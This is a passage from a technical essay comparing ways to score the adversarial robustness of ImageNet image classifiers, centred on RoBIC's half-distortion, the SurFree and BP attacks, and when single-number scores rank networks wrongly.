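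Separate scores also show what a defence has changed. *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (2022), by Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, who also co-wrote RoBIC, tested randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. The paper plotted the average distance of black-box attacks against accuracy. A small amount of noise reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet network, by 3%. Three times as much noise reduced it by 12% but did little to make the network harder to fool. Robust accuracy at a single budget would also have fallen with the extra noise, but it would not have shown whether the network had become easier to fool or just less accurate.

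Tibo and colleagues prove a simple bound that recombines the two separate numbers into a minimum accuracy. If a classifier has clean accuracy α, and perturbations from some source change its prediction on a share δ of images and the true label on a share τ, its accuracy on the perturbed images is at least α − δ − τ. With α = 80%, δ = 5% and τ = 1%, the classifier is right on at least 74% of the perturbed images.

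The same postulate makes a classifier that always returns the same label maximally robust, as Tibo and colleagues accept. Its half-distortion is infinite because no perturbation can change its few correct answers, although with ten equally common classes its median minimal distance over all images is zero. These results are consistent if D½ is read as a measure of stability alone, but a half-distortion reported without clean accuracy can't identify a good classifier.

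A more serious objection is that the half-distortion compares useful classifiers on different sets of images, because each model's score is a median over only the images that model gets right. Suppose a second classifier has the same distances as the one in the example, except that it also misclassifies the images with distances 0.1 and 0.2, even without a perturbation. The second classifier is no harder to fool than the first on any image.

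| | Clean accuracy | Distances of correctly classified images | Half-distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 80% | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Second classifier | 60% | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 3.0 | 0.5 |

As with the mean over correctly classified images, the additional mistakes improve the score by removing the smallest distances. Conversely, a classifier that barely learns to recognise two additional difficult pictures gets a worse score. This is probably common, since a picture that a network has barely learned to recognise is likely to lie close to the boundary.

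One remedy is to compare models only on the images that all of them classify correctly. The two classifiers have identical distances on the six images they both get right, so they tie. But the shared set shrinks as more models are compared, and adding one poor model can change every model's score. RoBIC's rule avoids this because a model's score depends on that model alone.

### Why half?

The name and the threshold come from radioactive half-life. An atom of a radioactive substance has the same chance of decaying in the next second however long it has already lasted, so a sample loses the same fraction of its remaining atoms every second. If correctly classified images behave like the atoms, with distortion in place of time, robust accuracy falls exponentially:

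η(D) = η(0)e^(−λD).

The constant λ says how fast the classifier loses images. At the half-distortion, η(0)e^(−λD½) = η(0)/2. Clean accuracy cancels, which leaves e^(−λD½) = 1/2 and hence

D½ = ln 2/λ ≈ 0.693/λ.

D½ doesn't depend on how many images the classifier got right to begin with, just as the half-life of a substance doesn't depend on the size of the sample. Together with the clean accuracy, D½ determines the entire curve, since the formula is equivalent to η(D) = η(0) · 2^(−D/D½). Each additional D½ of distortion therefore halves the accuracy.

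Under this form, nothing is special about one half. The distortion that removes any other fraction q of the correct answers is

D_q = ln(1/(1 − q))/λ = D½ · log₂(1/(1 − q)).

The factor after D½ depends only on q, so it is the same for every classifier. Choosing a tenth or nine tenths instead of half multiplies all the scores by the same number without changing the ranking. Half is a convention, as it is for half-life in physics, where one could equally well use the time in which a tenth of the atoms decay.

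The table shows the formula's results for two networks from RoBIC, AlexNet (2012) and the later, much more accurate SEResNeXt50. The last column gives the standard error for SEResNeXt50, the typical error from having only a sample of images. This estimate assumes that the exponential form holds and that 859 of the 1,000 images are correctly classified.

| Share of correct answers lost | Multiple of D½ | AlexNet, in grey levels | SEResNeXt50, in grey levels | Standard error |
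|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.074 | 0.014 | 0.009 | 15% |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.029 | 0.018 | 11% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 5% |
| 90% | 3.3 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 4% |

AlexNet's figure is about 1.6 times as high in every row.

If a curve is not exponential, the choice of fraction can change the ranking. The ten-image curve is not exponential, because it falls from 80% to 40% over a distortion of 0.4, from 40% to 20% over another 0.2, and from 20% to 10% over another 0.3. How well real networks fit the exponential form has to be measured, but using half has some practical advantages even where they don't fit it.

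One is precision, because the distortion that removes the first 5% of SEResNeXt50's correct answers depends on its 43 weakest images, and its sampling error in the table is three times that of the half-distortion. At such small distortions, RoBIC's requirement of whole grey levels also starts to matter. In a 224 × 224 colour picture, a distortion of 0.009 allows only about 12 of the 150,528 values to change, by one level each. The measured distance may then depend as much on the rounding method as on the network.

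At the other end of the curve, the sampling error is slightly smaller than at half, but failed attacks affect the score more. The 90% score is infinite if the attack fails on more than a tenth of the correctly classified images, whereas the half-distortion stays finite until the attack fails on more than half of them. Larger distortions are also more likely to change what the picture shows. Half is a reasonable compromise between images so close to the boundary that rounding dominates and images so far away that the attack may not find their true distances.

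A safety engineer may still prefer the distortion that breaks the first 5% or 10% of the images. A classifier that has lost half of its correct answers has usually been useless for some time. The postal service that McCoppin and colleagues imagined, whose handwriting reader stops paying for itself at a 5% error rate, has no interest in what happens at 50%. An attacker who can choose which picture to alter will also go for the weakest ones. Consider two invented classifiers, each with 100 correctly classified images:

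| | Classifier R | Classifier S |
|---|---|---|
| Distances | 10 images at 0.02, 90 at 0.5 | 50 images at 0.4, 50 at 1.0 |
| Distortion that breaks the first 10% | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Half-distortion | 0.5 | 0.4 |

R has the better half-distortion, but very small perturbations can fool it on ten images. S resists every perturbation below 0.4, so it is the better choice for most safety purposes.

Even the 10% score is relative to each model's own accuracy. When each model has lost a tenth of its correct answers, SEResNeXt50 is still right on 77% of the images and AlexNet on 51%. If an application needs 75% of the answers to be right, a more useful score is the distortion at which robust accuracy falls below 75%. Under the exponential form, this is about 0.023 grey levels for SEResNeXt50, while AlexNet is below 75% even without an attack.

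### AlexNet against SEResNeXt50

The two networks show how much depends on whether the score includes accuracy. In RoBIC, AlexNet has a half-distortion more than half as large again as SEResNeXt50's, so by this measure it is the more robust network. The median over all images gives the opposite order. Under the exponential form it is

D_med = D½ · log₂(2η(0)),

provided that clean accuracy is above 50%. For AlexNet, 2η(0) is 1.136 and its base-2 logarithm is only 0.18. For SEResNeXt50 the logarithm is 0.78.

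| | AlexNet | SEResNeXt50 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 56.8% | 85.9% |
| Half-distortion | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Robust accuracy at the half-distortion | 28.4% | 43.0% |
| Median over all images (exponential form) | 0.035 | 0.094 |
| Mean over all images (exponential form) | 0.156 | 0.149 |

AlexNet's median is low because its accuracy has less than seven percentage points to fall before it reaches 50%. The mean over all images, which equals the area under the curve, is nearly the same for both networks. Under the exponential form, SEResNeXt50 labels more images correctly at every distortion up to about 0.19 grey levels, where both networks have about 28% accuracy. AlexNet labels more correctly beyond that point. SEResNeXt50 is therefore the better choice over almost the whole range in which either network would be useful.

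AlexNet's lead of 0.07 in half-distortion is about five times its standard error, which is too large to be a sampling accident. But the two scores are computed on different sets of images. SEResNeXt50 gets at least 291 images right that AlexNet gets wrong, and these make up at least a third of the images used to compute its score. If they are harder than average, they lower SEResNeXt50's half-distortion.

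Suppose SEResNeXt50 correctly classifies all 568 images that AlexNet does, plus 291 others. If those 291 were exactly the images on which SEResNeXt50 is easiest to fool, they could account for the whole gap, because without them the exponential form gives it a half-distortion of 0.12 × log₂(859/284) ≈ 0.19, level with AlexNet's. It is more plausible that only some of the 291 are among its easiest to fool, in which case AlexNet is somewhat harder to fool on the images that both networks classify correctly.

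An old and inaccurate network can do well here because the half-distortion measures what Furon calls security, which is correct behaviour on images that an attacker has altered on purpose. High accuracy on clean images doesn't guarantee security, and Furon points out that a less accurate classifier can be more secure, in relative terms, than a more accurate one. He separates security from two properties that people often confuse with it: generalisation, which is correct behaviour on new images, and robustness, by which he means correct behaviour on noisy ones. Ordinary networks can be good at both and still have terrible security. In one of his examples, random noise has to reach a distortion of 84.9 grey levels before a network mislabels a picture of a nail, while a white-box attack needs only 0.2.

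### One architecture, different training

The training method can affect how hard a network is to fool far more than the architecture does. Among the 14 RoBIC networks with half-distortions between 0.08 and 0.19, the highest value is only about 2.4 times the lowest, even though the networks differ greatly in design and clean accuracy. The half-distortion of ResNet-50 alone ranges from 0.10 to 2.56, a factor of about 26, depending on how its developers trained it. The version with the highest value was trained on perturbed images, a method called adversarial training.

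The adversarially trained ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of only 60.8%, close to AlexNet's, and the half-distortion alone doesn't show this loss of accuracy. The loss doesn't reverse the ranking, though. Under the exponential form, the model's median over all images is 2.56 × log₂(1.216) ≈ 0.72 grey levels, compared with 0.094 for SEResNeXt50, so its lead shrinks from a factor of 21 to a factor of 8. SEResNeXt50 has the higher robust accuracy only up to about 0.06 grey levels.

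The choice between the half-distortion and the median therefore matters most when networks differ little in robustness but a lot in accuracy, as AlexNet and SEResNeXt50 do. The adversarially trained network gets about four in ten unaltered pictures wrong, and users can't tell from a robustness score whether that is acceptable for their purpose. Furon calls adversarial training the only defence that nobody has broken, but he lists lost accuracy, heavy computation and instability as drawbacks. Its strength also varies, and his slides include ResNet-50 versions with training budgets of 0.05, 0.5 and 3.0.

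### Has anyone else used it?

The half-distortion does not seem to have been widely adopted. A limited search found no later benchmark that uses it, though one may exist. RobustBench uses accuracy at a fixed budget, and Scionis and colleagues use the area under the curve. The adversarial robustness benchmarks described in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* use accuracy on perturbed images, and one of them adds robustness curves.

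The RoBIC team has also reported robustness in other ways. The 2022 study of randomized smoothing gives average L2 distances on the 0-to-1 scale for 200 ImageNet images. In his 2024 slides, Furon keeps the best-effort rule and the distortion in grey levels, but compares an ordinary ResNet-50, an adversarially trained one and AlexNet by plotting their whole curves. Each curve starts at the network's clean accuracy and shows how quickly the network loses it, so the reader can see both without a formula.

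Fixed budgets probably remain the norm partly out of habit, but they also suit the available tools. Writing about formal verification in 2025, Hoos, van Rijn and their colleagues state that researchers generally measure robustness as accuracy at a chosen ε. A verifier checks one budget at a time, so one run over the test set gives the accuracy at that budget only. To find the half-distortion, an evaluator would have to repeat the run at different budgets until accuracy fell to half.

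## Why does a classifier get one half-distortion for white-box and another for black-box attacks?

RoBIC gives every classifier two half-distortions because it runs one white-box and one black-box attack. For EfficientNet, an ImageNet network, the white-box score is 0.17 grey levels and the black-box score is 3.56. Both attacks run on the same images, so the scores would be equal if both attacks found the minimal distances. The white-box attack needs at most 0.17 grey levels to fool EfficientNet on half of the images it classifies correctly, so the black-box score is at least about 21 times too large as an estimate of the minimal distance.

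### The white-box attack

Maho and colleagues wanted one fast white-box attack and one fast black-box attack. For the white-box attack, they chose BP, which Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues presented in *Walking on the Edge* (2019). Carlini–Wagner and DDN waste effort by repeatedly crossing the boundary in both directions as they shrink the perturbation, and BP was designed to avoid this by moving along the boundary.

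BP can shorten the perturbation because the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary. The part of the perturbation along the gradient moves the image to the boundary, while the sideways part only adds length. Once the image fools the classifier, BP keeps the part along the gradient and shrinks the sideways part until the whole perturbation is a set fraction of its previous length.

In the earlier two-pixel example, the smallest perturbation has length 0.2. Suppose BP has reached the boundary with a perturbation of length 0.25, made up of 0.2 along the gradient and 0.15 sideways. With the fraction set to 90%, the next perturbation has length 0.225, and its sideways part is √(0.225² − 0.2²) ≈ 0.10. The step after that gives 0.2025. The next target would be 0.182, which is too short to reach the boundary, so BP removes the sideways part and arrives at 0.2. A network's boundary bends, so BP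 recomputes the gradient at every step and shortens the perturbation by less each time.

Maho and colleagues changed how BP reaches the boundary. A fixed step size is too large for images near the boundary and too small for those further away, so they use the linear formula to choose a step size for each image. With that step size, BP should reach the boundary in a third of the permitted iterations, which leaves the rest for reducing the distortion.

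BP, Carlini–Wagner and projected gradient descent (PGD) all reached the same half-distortion on EfficientNet when given enough gradient computations, and BP reached it first. Agreement between three differently designed attacks is good evidence that the white-box score is close to the true value, although all three rely on the same gradients and the test covered only one network.

### The black-box attack

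The black-box attack, SurFree, sees only the predicted label. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020), in *SurFree*, describe a search that works as follows:

1. Add noise to the image until the label is wrong, then move back towards the original by repeated halving until the image is just beyond the boundary, at some distance d.
2. Choose a random direction at right angles to the line between the original and this point. The line and the direction together define a plane.
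3. Test points in this plane at angles of 30, 20 and 10 degrees on either side of the line, and stop at the first wrong label. The point at angle θ lies at distance d cos θ from the original, so a success at 30 degrees reduces the distance by 13% and one at 20 degrees by 6%.
4. After a success, refine the angle with up to ten more queries and continue from the new point. After six failures, discard the direction and try another with slightly smaller angles.

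The distance d cos θ comes from assuming the boundary crosses the plane in a straight line. The point on that line nearest to the original then lies on the circle whose diameter joins the original to the current point, so SurFree only needs to search along this circle.

SurFree's competitors HopSkipJump (HSJA), GeoDA and QEBA first estimate which way the boundary faces by submitting many slightly altered images and recording their labels. The perturbation doesn't shrink during these queries. SurFree uses no queries for such estimates. It builds its random directions from low-frequency patterns within blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, similar to those in JPEG compression, and adapts the patterns' strength to the picture. On ResNet-18, choosing directions this way reduced the mean L2 distance after 1,000 queries from 17.2 to 10.2.

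Maho and colleagues compared SurFree with RayS, GeoDA and QEBA on EfficientNet to choose an attack for RoBIC. SurFree and RayS converged within 3,000 queries, and SurFree's distortion was much lower, as expected, since RayS minimises L∞ distance. GeoDA and QEBA were still improving at 5,000 queries. RoBIC therefore runs SurFree alone, with 5,000 queries per image.

This comparison ended while two competitors were still improving, so it shows that SurFree is fast but not that it is the strongest attack. In the 2020 tests on ResNet-18, QEBA overtook SurFree at about 3,750 queries. After 10,000 queries, the mean L2 distance over 350 images was 2.09 for QEBA, 2.72 for SurFree, 3.48 for HSJA and 4.63 for GeoDA.

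SurFree also stops improving well before it reaches the smallest perturbation, as EfficientNet's two scores show. One reason may be that RoBIC rounds the image after every black-box iteration. At a distortion of 3.56, turning the perturbation by three degrees changes a typical pixel value by only about 0.2 levels, and rounding to the nearest level would undo most of that change.

### Sixteen pairs of scores

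The table gives both half-distortions, in grey levels, for all 16 RoBIC networks, with the ratios calculated from them. Two of the ResNet-50 versions come from the software libraries timm and torchvision.

| Network | White-box | Black-box | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DualPathNetworks 68b | 0.08 | 3.82 | 48 |
| RegNetY 032 | 0.11 | 4.94 | 45 |
| SEResNeXt50 | 0.12 | 5.01 | 42 |
| CSPResNeXt50 | 0.13 | 4.48 | 34 |
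| MobileNetV2 | 0.09 | 2.90 | 32 |
| ResNet-50 (timm) | 0.15 | 4.35 | 29 |
| ReXNet 200 | 0.14 | 3.89 | 28 |
| ResNet-50 (torchvision) | 0.10 | 2.77 | 28 |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 2.44 | 27 |
| MixNet Large | 0.12 | 2.96 | 25 |
| EfficientNet EdgeTPU Small | 0.15 | 3.16 | 21 |
| EfficientNet | 0.17 | 3.56 | 21 |
| EfficientNet AdvProp | 0.31 | 4.35 | 14 |
| EfficientNet NoisyStudent | 0.19 | 2.37 | 12 |
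| AlexNet | 0.19 | 2.17 | 11 |
| ResNet-50 (adversarially trained) | 2.56 | 9.88 | 3.9 |

These ratios don't quite match the ones Maho and colleagues state. Maho and colleagues give an average factor of 20, but the mean of the 16 ratios is 26 and the median is 27. For the two networks trained with adversarial images, they give factors of 4 (ResNet-50) and 10 (EfficientNet AdvProp). The ratio in the table is also 4 for ResNet-50, but it is 14 for AdvProp, a difference too large to come from rounding the scores to two decimals.

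Maho and colleagues also report a negative correlation between the two scores, with some exceptions such as VGG16 and AdvProp. The table doesn't support this. The rank correlation is +0.14 over all 16 networks and −0.04 without the adversarially trained ResNet-50. Leaving out AdvProp as well lowers it to −0.16, but this negative value depends on AlexNet and NoisyStudent, which have fairly high white-box scores and the two lowest black-box scores. Without them, the correlation is +0.34 over the remaining 12 networks. With so few networks, none of these values is clearly different from zero.

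Good evidence supports their more modest conclusion that robustness to one kind of attack doesn't imply robustness to the other. NoisyStudent, for example, has the same architecture as the standard EfficientNet but was trained differently. It is slightly harder to fool with gradients (0.19 against 0.17) but much easier to fool without them (2.37 against 3.56).

### Why a search without gradients ends so far away

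Most of the gap comes from the number of dimensions. Suppose that the boundary near an image is flat, that it lies at distance r, and that N is the direction leading straight to it. An image that moves in another direction v reaches the boundary after travelling

r / |v·N|,

where v and N both have length 1. The squares of v's components along n perpendicular axes add up to 1, so for a random v each square is 1/n on average. A typical value of |v·N| is therefore about 1/√n, and a random direction has to go about √n times as far as the shortest one. For a 224 × 224 colour picture, √n is 388. Furon's picture of a nail fits this well, because random noise had to be about 425 times as large as the white-box perturbation.

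*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derives the same √n scaling for uniform and Gaussian noise on linear classifiers with random weights. It also reports that its bounds accurately predict how much noise deep image networks tolerate.

A search can find a shorter perturbation by combining many random directions than by using only one. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove that if the boundary is nearly flat, the shortest perturbation that combines m random directions is about √(n/m) times as long as the shortest perturbation overall. They tested this on two ImageNet networks and two small ones, with 1,000 images each. When m was 1% of n, the formula predicted a factor of 10. The measured factors were 4% higher on average for the ImageNet networks and 5% and 10% higher for the small ones.

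The formula also gives a rough prediction for SurFree. On a perfectly flat boundary, SurFree would find the best combination of all the directions it had tried, because each step moves to the nearest boundary point in a new plane. At roughly 6 to 16 queries per direction, 5,000 queries cover about 310 to 830 directions, so √(n/m) is between 13 and 22. This is not far from RoBIC's median ratio of 27, even though the calculation ignores rounding, the low-frequency patterns and any curvature. We should therefore expect a large gap between the two scores even for a very simple boundary.

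White-box attacks avoid this problem because the gradient points along N from the start. Label-only attacks start with almost no information about N, and each query reveals only which side of the boundary one image is on.

### Distance or curvature?

Maho and colleagues interpret the two scores in opposite ways in the RoBIC paper. According to the results section, the white-box score shows how close natural images are to the boundary and the black-box score shows how complex the boundary is. According to the conclusion, the white-box score reflects how curved the boundaries are and the black-box score indicates how far away they are.

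The geometry supports the white-box results. The white-box attack comes much closer to the minimal distance than the black-box attack does. A flat boundary and a sharply curved one can be the same minimal distance from an image, so the white-box score can't measure curvature.

The results section is less convincing on the black-box score. Suppose two classifiers have flat boundaries at distances of 0.1 and 0.2, and a label-only search stops at 25 times the minimal distance on both. Their black-box scores are 2.5 and 5.0, although the boundaries are equally complex. The black-box score depends on both the distance to the boundary and how hard it is to find the shortest way there.

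The ratio of the two scores is a better clue to the boundary's shape, because it doesn't depend on the distance to the boundary when the boundary is flat. A boundary that wraps around the image lowers the ratio, since random directions meet it sooner, and one that bends away from the image raises it. But the ratio also depends on how well SurFree's low-frequency patterns match N and on how early the search stalls. RoBIC's ratios vary by a factor of 12, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much of that is due to curvature.

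### What newer attacks change

The black-box scores are upper bounds, so a better label-only attack can lower them without any change to the classifiers. Several such attacks have appeared since 2020. CGBA combines SurFree's search in planes with GeoDA's estimate of the boundary's direction. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) and *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) both describe it as state of the art. SQBA adds gradients from a substitute model to HSJA's estimates, according to *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025). *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) notes that attacks that estimate the boundary's direction typically still need many queries.

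Substitute models help because different networks tend to be sensitive to similar directions. In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) computed gradients for up to 9,000 images on a substitute network, usually DenseNet-121. They used these gradients to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it. Existing label-only attacks then drew their random directions from the autoencoder's compressed space instead of from all possible images. In terms of the flat-boundary calculation, these directions are much closer to N than fully random ones are.

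On an EfficientNet, this lowered HSJA's median L2 distance from 2.05 to between 1.30 and 1.49, depending on the settings. In grey levels, the distance fell from 1.35 to between 0.85 and 0.98, compared with 3.56 for EfficientNet in RoBIC. Like the half-distortion, these are medians over correctly classified images. The comparison with RoBIC is rough because Liu and colleagues used 100 different images and ran the attacks until they had nearly converged. HSJA dates from 2020, so much of the difference from RoBIC's score may come from the number of queries or rounding rather than from progress in attacks.

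Better attacks could also change RoBIC's ranking, because they don't seem to lower every score by the same factor. In Liu and colleagues' tests, restricting HSJA's directions reduced the median distance by about two thirds on a network that identifies birds, but only by about a sixth on one that identifies cars. The choice of attack can also change which network is easier to fool. With HSJA, a vision transformer was easier to fool than EfficientNet (1.63 against 2.05), but with Sign-Opt, another label-only attack, it was slightly harder (5.57 against 5.32). When Sign-Opt's directions were restricted, the transformer was easier to fool with that attack too.

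In the same study, Liu and colleagues found that perturbations of adversarially trained networks are concentrated in fewer components than those of ordinary networks. This could make a good direction easier to find by trial and error, which may explain the low ratio of the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

An attacker with a substitute model also knows more than the one SurFree assumes, even though neither can see inside the target. A black-box half-distortion is therefore hard to interpret unless we know the attack, the number of queries and which other models the attacker may use. RoBIC's black-box attack is SurFree, with 5,000 queries and no other models.

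## When does a single number rank classifiers wrongly?

A single number can safely rank two classifiers if one robustness curve is at least as high as the other at every budget. Robust accuracy at any budget, the median over all images and the area under the curve then never rank them in opposite orders. If the curves cross, each classifier is more robust over part of the range, and the ranking depends on which part the number reflects.

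How easily curves cross depends on their shape. The half-distortion comes with the assumption that robust accuracy falls exponentially, η(D) = η(0)e^(−λD). Two different exponential curves cross at most once, and they never cross if both classifiers have the same clean accuracy. If real curves had this shape, clean accuracy and the half-distortion would be enough to predict every crossing.

### How good is the evidence for the exponential form?

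Maho and colleagues noticed the exponential shape after looking at many curves for different networks and attacks. They report an average R² of 99%, but they give no fits for individual networks and don't compare the exponential with any other shape.

R² measures how much of the variation in the data a fitted curve accounts for:

R² = 1 − Σ(ηᵢ − η̂ᵢ)² / Σ(ηᵢ − η̄)².

Here ηᵢ is the measured accuracy at the i-th distortion, η̂ᵢ is the fitted value and η̄ is the average of the measured values. A robustness curve falls from its clean accuracy to nearly zero, which makes the denominator large, so almost any smoothly falling curve gets a high R². Even when the measured curve is a straight line from 100% to 0%, the best-fitting exponential that starts at 100% has an R² of about 92%.

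A closer alternative is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the distances follow a bell curve. Its two parameters are the median and the spread σ, the standard deviation of the logarithms. An exponential fits a log-normal with σ = 1 and the same median with an R² of 99.3%, calculated at 17 evenly spaced distortions from zero to four times the median. An R² of 99% is therefore not enough to distinguish the two shapes, although they differ greatly at small distortions. The table gives the distortion that removes a given share of the correct answers, in multiples of the half-distortion.

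| Share of correct answers lost | Exponential | Log-normal, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.098 |
| 5% | 0.074 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 3.6 |

R² barely reflects the difference because it depends on absolute errors. At a tenth of the half-distortion, the exponential has lost 6.7% of the correct answers and the log-normal 1.1%. These losses differ by a factor of six, but by less than six percentage points on a curve that falls by nearly a hundred.

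An evaluator who reads the half-distortion directly off the measured curve gets the correct value, but can go wrong by using it to infer the rest of the curve. If the distances were log-normal with σ = 1, the exponential formula would underestimate the distortion that breaks the first 5% of the images by a factor of 2.6.

### What verification found on MNIST

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Bosman, Berger and colleagues directly examined the shape of the distribution of minimal distances. For each image, they searched for the critical ε, the largest perturbation size up to which a verifier can prove that the label stays correct. The critical ε equals the minimal distance, apart from a negligible difference.

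The study tested 12 fully connected networks for handwritten digits, all trained without adversarial training and widely used in verification research. For each network, it took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images of MNIST and dropped those the network misclassified, which left between 76 and 100 per set. It searched 200 perturbation sizes from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, measured in L∞ on the 0-to-1 scale. The verifier ran out of time or memory near the critical value for only 2.6% of the images, so nearly all the results are accurate to within one step.

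Bosman and colleagues then compared the distances with a log-normal distribution using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest vertical gap between the measured and theoretical cumulative curves. At the 5% significance level, the test did not reject the log-normal for 11 of the 12 networks. They also found no significant difference between training and test images for any network.

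A distribution can pass this test without being the right one. With 100 images, the standard test allows a gap of up to about 14 percentage points between the theoretical and measured curves, and it is too lenient if the theoretical curve was fitted to the same images. When Bosman and colleagues measured 400 further training images for five of the networks, the log-normal no longer passed, although the new curves looked much like the old ones. They attribute this to the test, which they consider too strict for large samples, particularly when the distances lie on a grid. But the log-normal could equally be only a good approximation, and 400 images could be enough to show the error.

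The exponential form does much worse on these networks. An exponential distribution's standard deviation equals its mean, but in the published figures for the five networks, the standard deviation is 0.41 to 0.73 times the mean in the first sample and 0.44 to 0.86 times in the larger one. The lower ratios correspond to a log-normal with σ of about 0.4 to 0.5. For σ = 0.5, an exponential with the same mean would be 27 percentage points too low at its worst point, about twice the gap the test allows with 100 images.

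The two shapes also describe different kinds of classifier. If the distortion increases in steps of a quarter of the median distance, an exponential classifier loses 16% of its remaining correct answers at every step. A log-normal classifier with σ = 0.5 loses 0.3% at the first step, 8% at the second, 22% at the third and 30% at the fourth. The log-normal curve is nearly flat at first because very few images lie close to the boundary, then falls steeply.

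### From digits to photographs

These results don't show that curves for ImageNet networks are log-normal. MNIST images have 784 values, most of them close to black or white, while the images in RoBIC have 150,528. Maho and colleagues chose ImageNet partly because they think digits and tiny pictures don't reflect the complexity of the problem. The norm also differs, which can change the shape of the curve.

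RoBIC's average R² of 99% is some evidence against a direct transfer. Over the same range as before, the best exponential fit to a log-normal with σ = 0.5 has an R² of only about 91%. If Maho and colleagues calculated R² over a comparable range, most of their curves were not shaped like those of the typical MNIST network. A wider log-normal, with σ near 1, would still be consistent with their result.

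ImageNet curves might also be expected to fall sooner, because a network that misclassifies a fifth of its images probably has many images just on the wrong side of the boundary, and so probably many just on the right side. Very small distortions are enough to make it misclassify those on the right side. A digit classifier with 99% accuracy has few images near the boundary on either side. The MNIST results fit this explanation, though the evidence comes from only one network. The network with by far the lowest accuracy, about 75%, also has the highest ratio of standard deviation to mean (0.73 and 0.86) and so comes closest to an exponential.

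Bosman and colleagues also tested convolutional networks, which are closer in design to the networks in RoBIC. On MNIST, the test rejected the log-normal for both ordinary convolutional networks they tried. However, for more than three quarters of the test images, the verifier failed on some perturbation sizes near the critical value, so the measured distribution may differ from the true one. On CIFAR-10, the verifier solved none of the queries for 19% to 62% of the test images, depending on the network, and the researchers drew no general conclusions from the remaining images.

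Adversarial training can also change the curve's shape. For two fully connected MNIST architectures, the ordinary versions passed the log-normal test, but all four adversarially trained versions failed it on test images. For one architecture on a dataset of German traffic signs, the ordinary version failed and the adversarially trained versions passed, though many verification runs for the traffic-sign networks again ended without an answer. There is therefore no good reason to assume that adversarially trained and ordinary networks have curves of the same shape, and these are the two kinds of network people most often want to compare.

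### Where two exponential curves cross

The exponential form is still a useful first approximation for locating a crossing. At the crossing, both classifiers have the same robust accuracy:

η₁(0)e^(−λ₁D) = η₂(0)e^(−λ₂D).

Taking logarithms and solving for D gives

D = ln(η₁(0)/η₂(0)) / (λ₁ − λ₂), with λ = ln 2/D½.

If classifier 1 has the higher clean accuracy, the logarithm is positive, so D is positive only if λ₁ is larger than λ₂. The curves therefore cross only if the classifier with the higher clean accuracy has the smaller half-distortion. If it has the larger half-distortion, it is more accurate at every distortion.

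RoBIC includes two versions of ResNet-50 that illustrate this. The version from the timm library has a clean accuracy of 80.5% and a white-box half-distortion of 0.15 grey levels, while the adversarially trained version has 60.8% and 2.56. This gives λ₁ = 4.62 and λ₂ = 0.27, and hence

D = ln(80.5/60.8) / (4.62 − 0.27) ≈ 0.281/4.35 ≈ 0.065 grey levels.

The timm version is more accurate than the adversarially trained version at distortions below 0.065 grey levels and less accurate above that. At 0.065 grey levels, both classify about 60% of the images correctly, and at most about 640 of the 150,528 values in a stored picture can have changed. The timm version is therefore the better choice only if attacks are absent or extremely weak.

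This conclusion depends little on the exponential form. If both networks had log-normal distances with the same half-distortions as before, the crossing would be at about 0.075 grey levels for σ = 1 and 0.11 for σ = 0.5. Both values, like the exponential one, are far below one grey level.

The exact crossing point matters more when two networks are closer together. EfficientNet NoisyStudent has a clean accuracy of 82.7% and a half-distortion of 0.19, while ReXNet 200 has 85.4% and 0.14. Under the formula, their accuracy curves cross at about 0.025 grey levels, where both networks still classify roughly 76% of the images correctly. Changing either clean accuracy by one or two percentage points would move this crossing a long way, because the logarithm of the ratio of two nearly equal accuracies is close to zero.

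### Crossings in measured curves

Measured curves can also cross after starting at the same point, which two exponential curves cannot do. Bosman and colleagues compared two of their MNIST networks, called net and relu_4_1024, testing each on the training images it classified correctly, so both curves start at 100%. At an L∞ budget of 0.012, net still classified all of its images correctly and relu_4_1024 classified 93%. At 0.04, net had fallen to 49% and relu_4_1024 to 66%.

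The network relu_4_1024 had the highest median critical ε of all 12 networks on the training images, so it would rank first by the median, or the half-distortion. But very small perturbations fool it on some images. For perturbations of 0.012, a budget that Bosman and colleagues describe as widely used, the network net is the better choice.

In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) found crossings among networks trained to resist attacks. They used published CIFAR-10 networks that differ in training but share a small architecture of two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They estimated the L∞ distances on the full test set with projected gradient descent. The table converts their error rates into robust accuracy.

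| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularisation for L∞ and L1 together | 46% | 26% | 9% |
| Ordinary training | 40% | 1% | 0% |

Margin regularisation trains a network to push its boundary away from the training images. Among the four robust networks, the one with plain adversarial training ranks first at a budget of one grey level, third at four and last, by only one percentage point, at eight. All three budgets are within the range that CIFAR-10 papers normally use, so a paper that reported only one could make adversarial training look like the best or the worst of the four methods.

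Papers commonly reported robustness at only one perturbation threshold. Risse and colleagues surveyed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for a single threshold, five for two or more, and five for a wide range. Three of the last five studied randomized smoothing, which already produces a guaranteed safe distance for each image.

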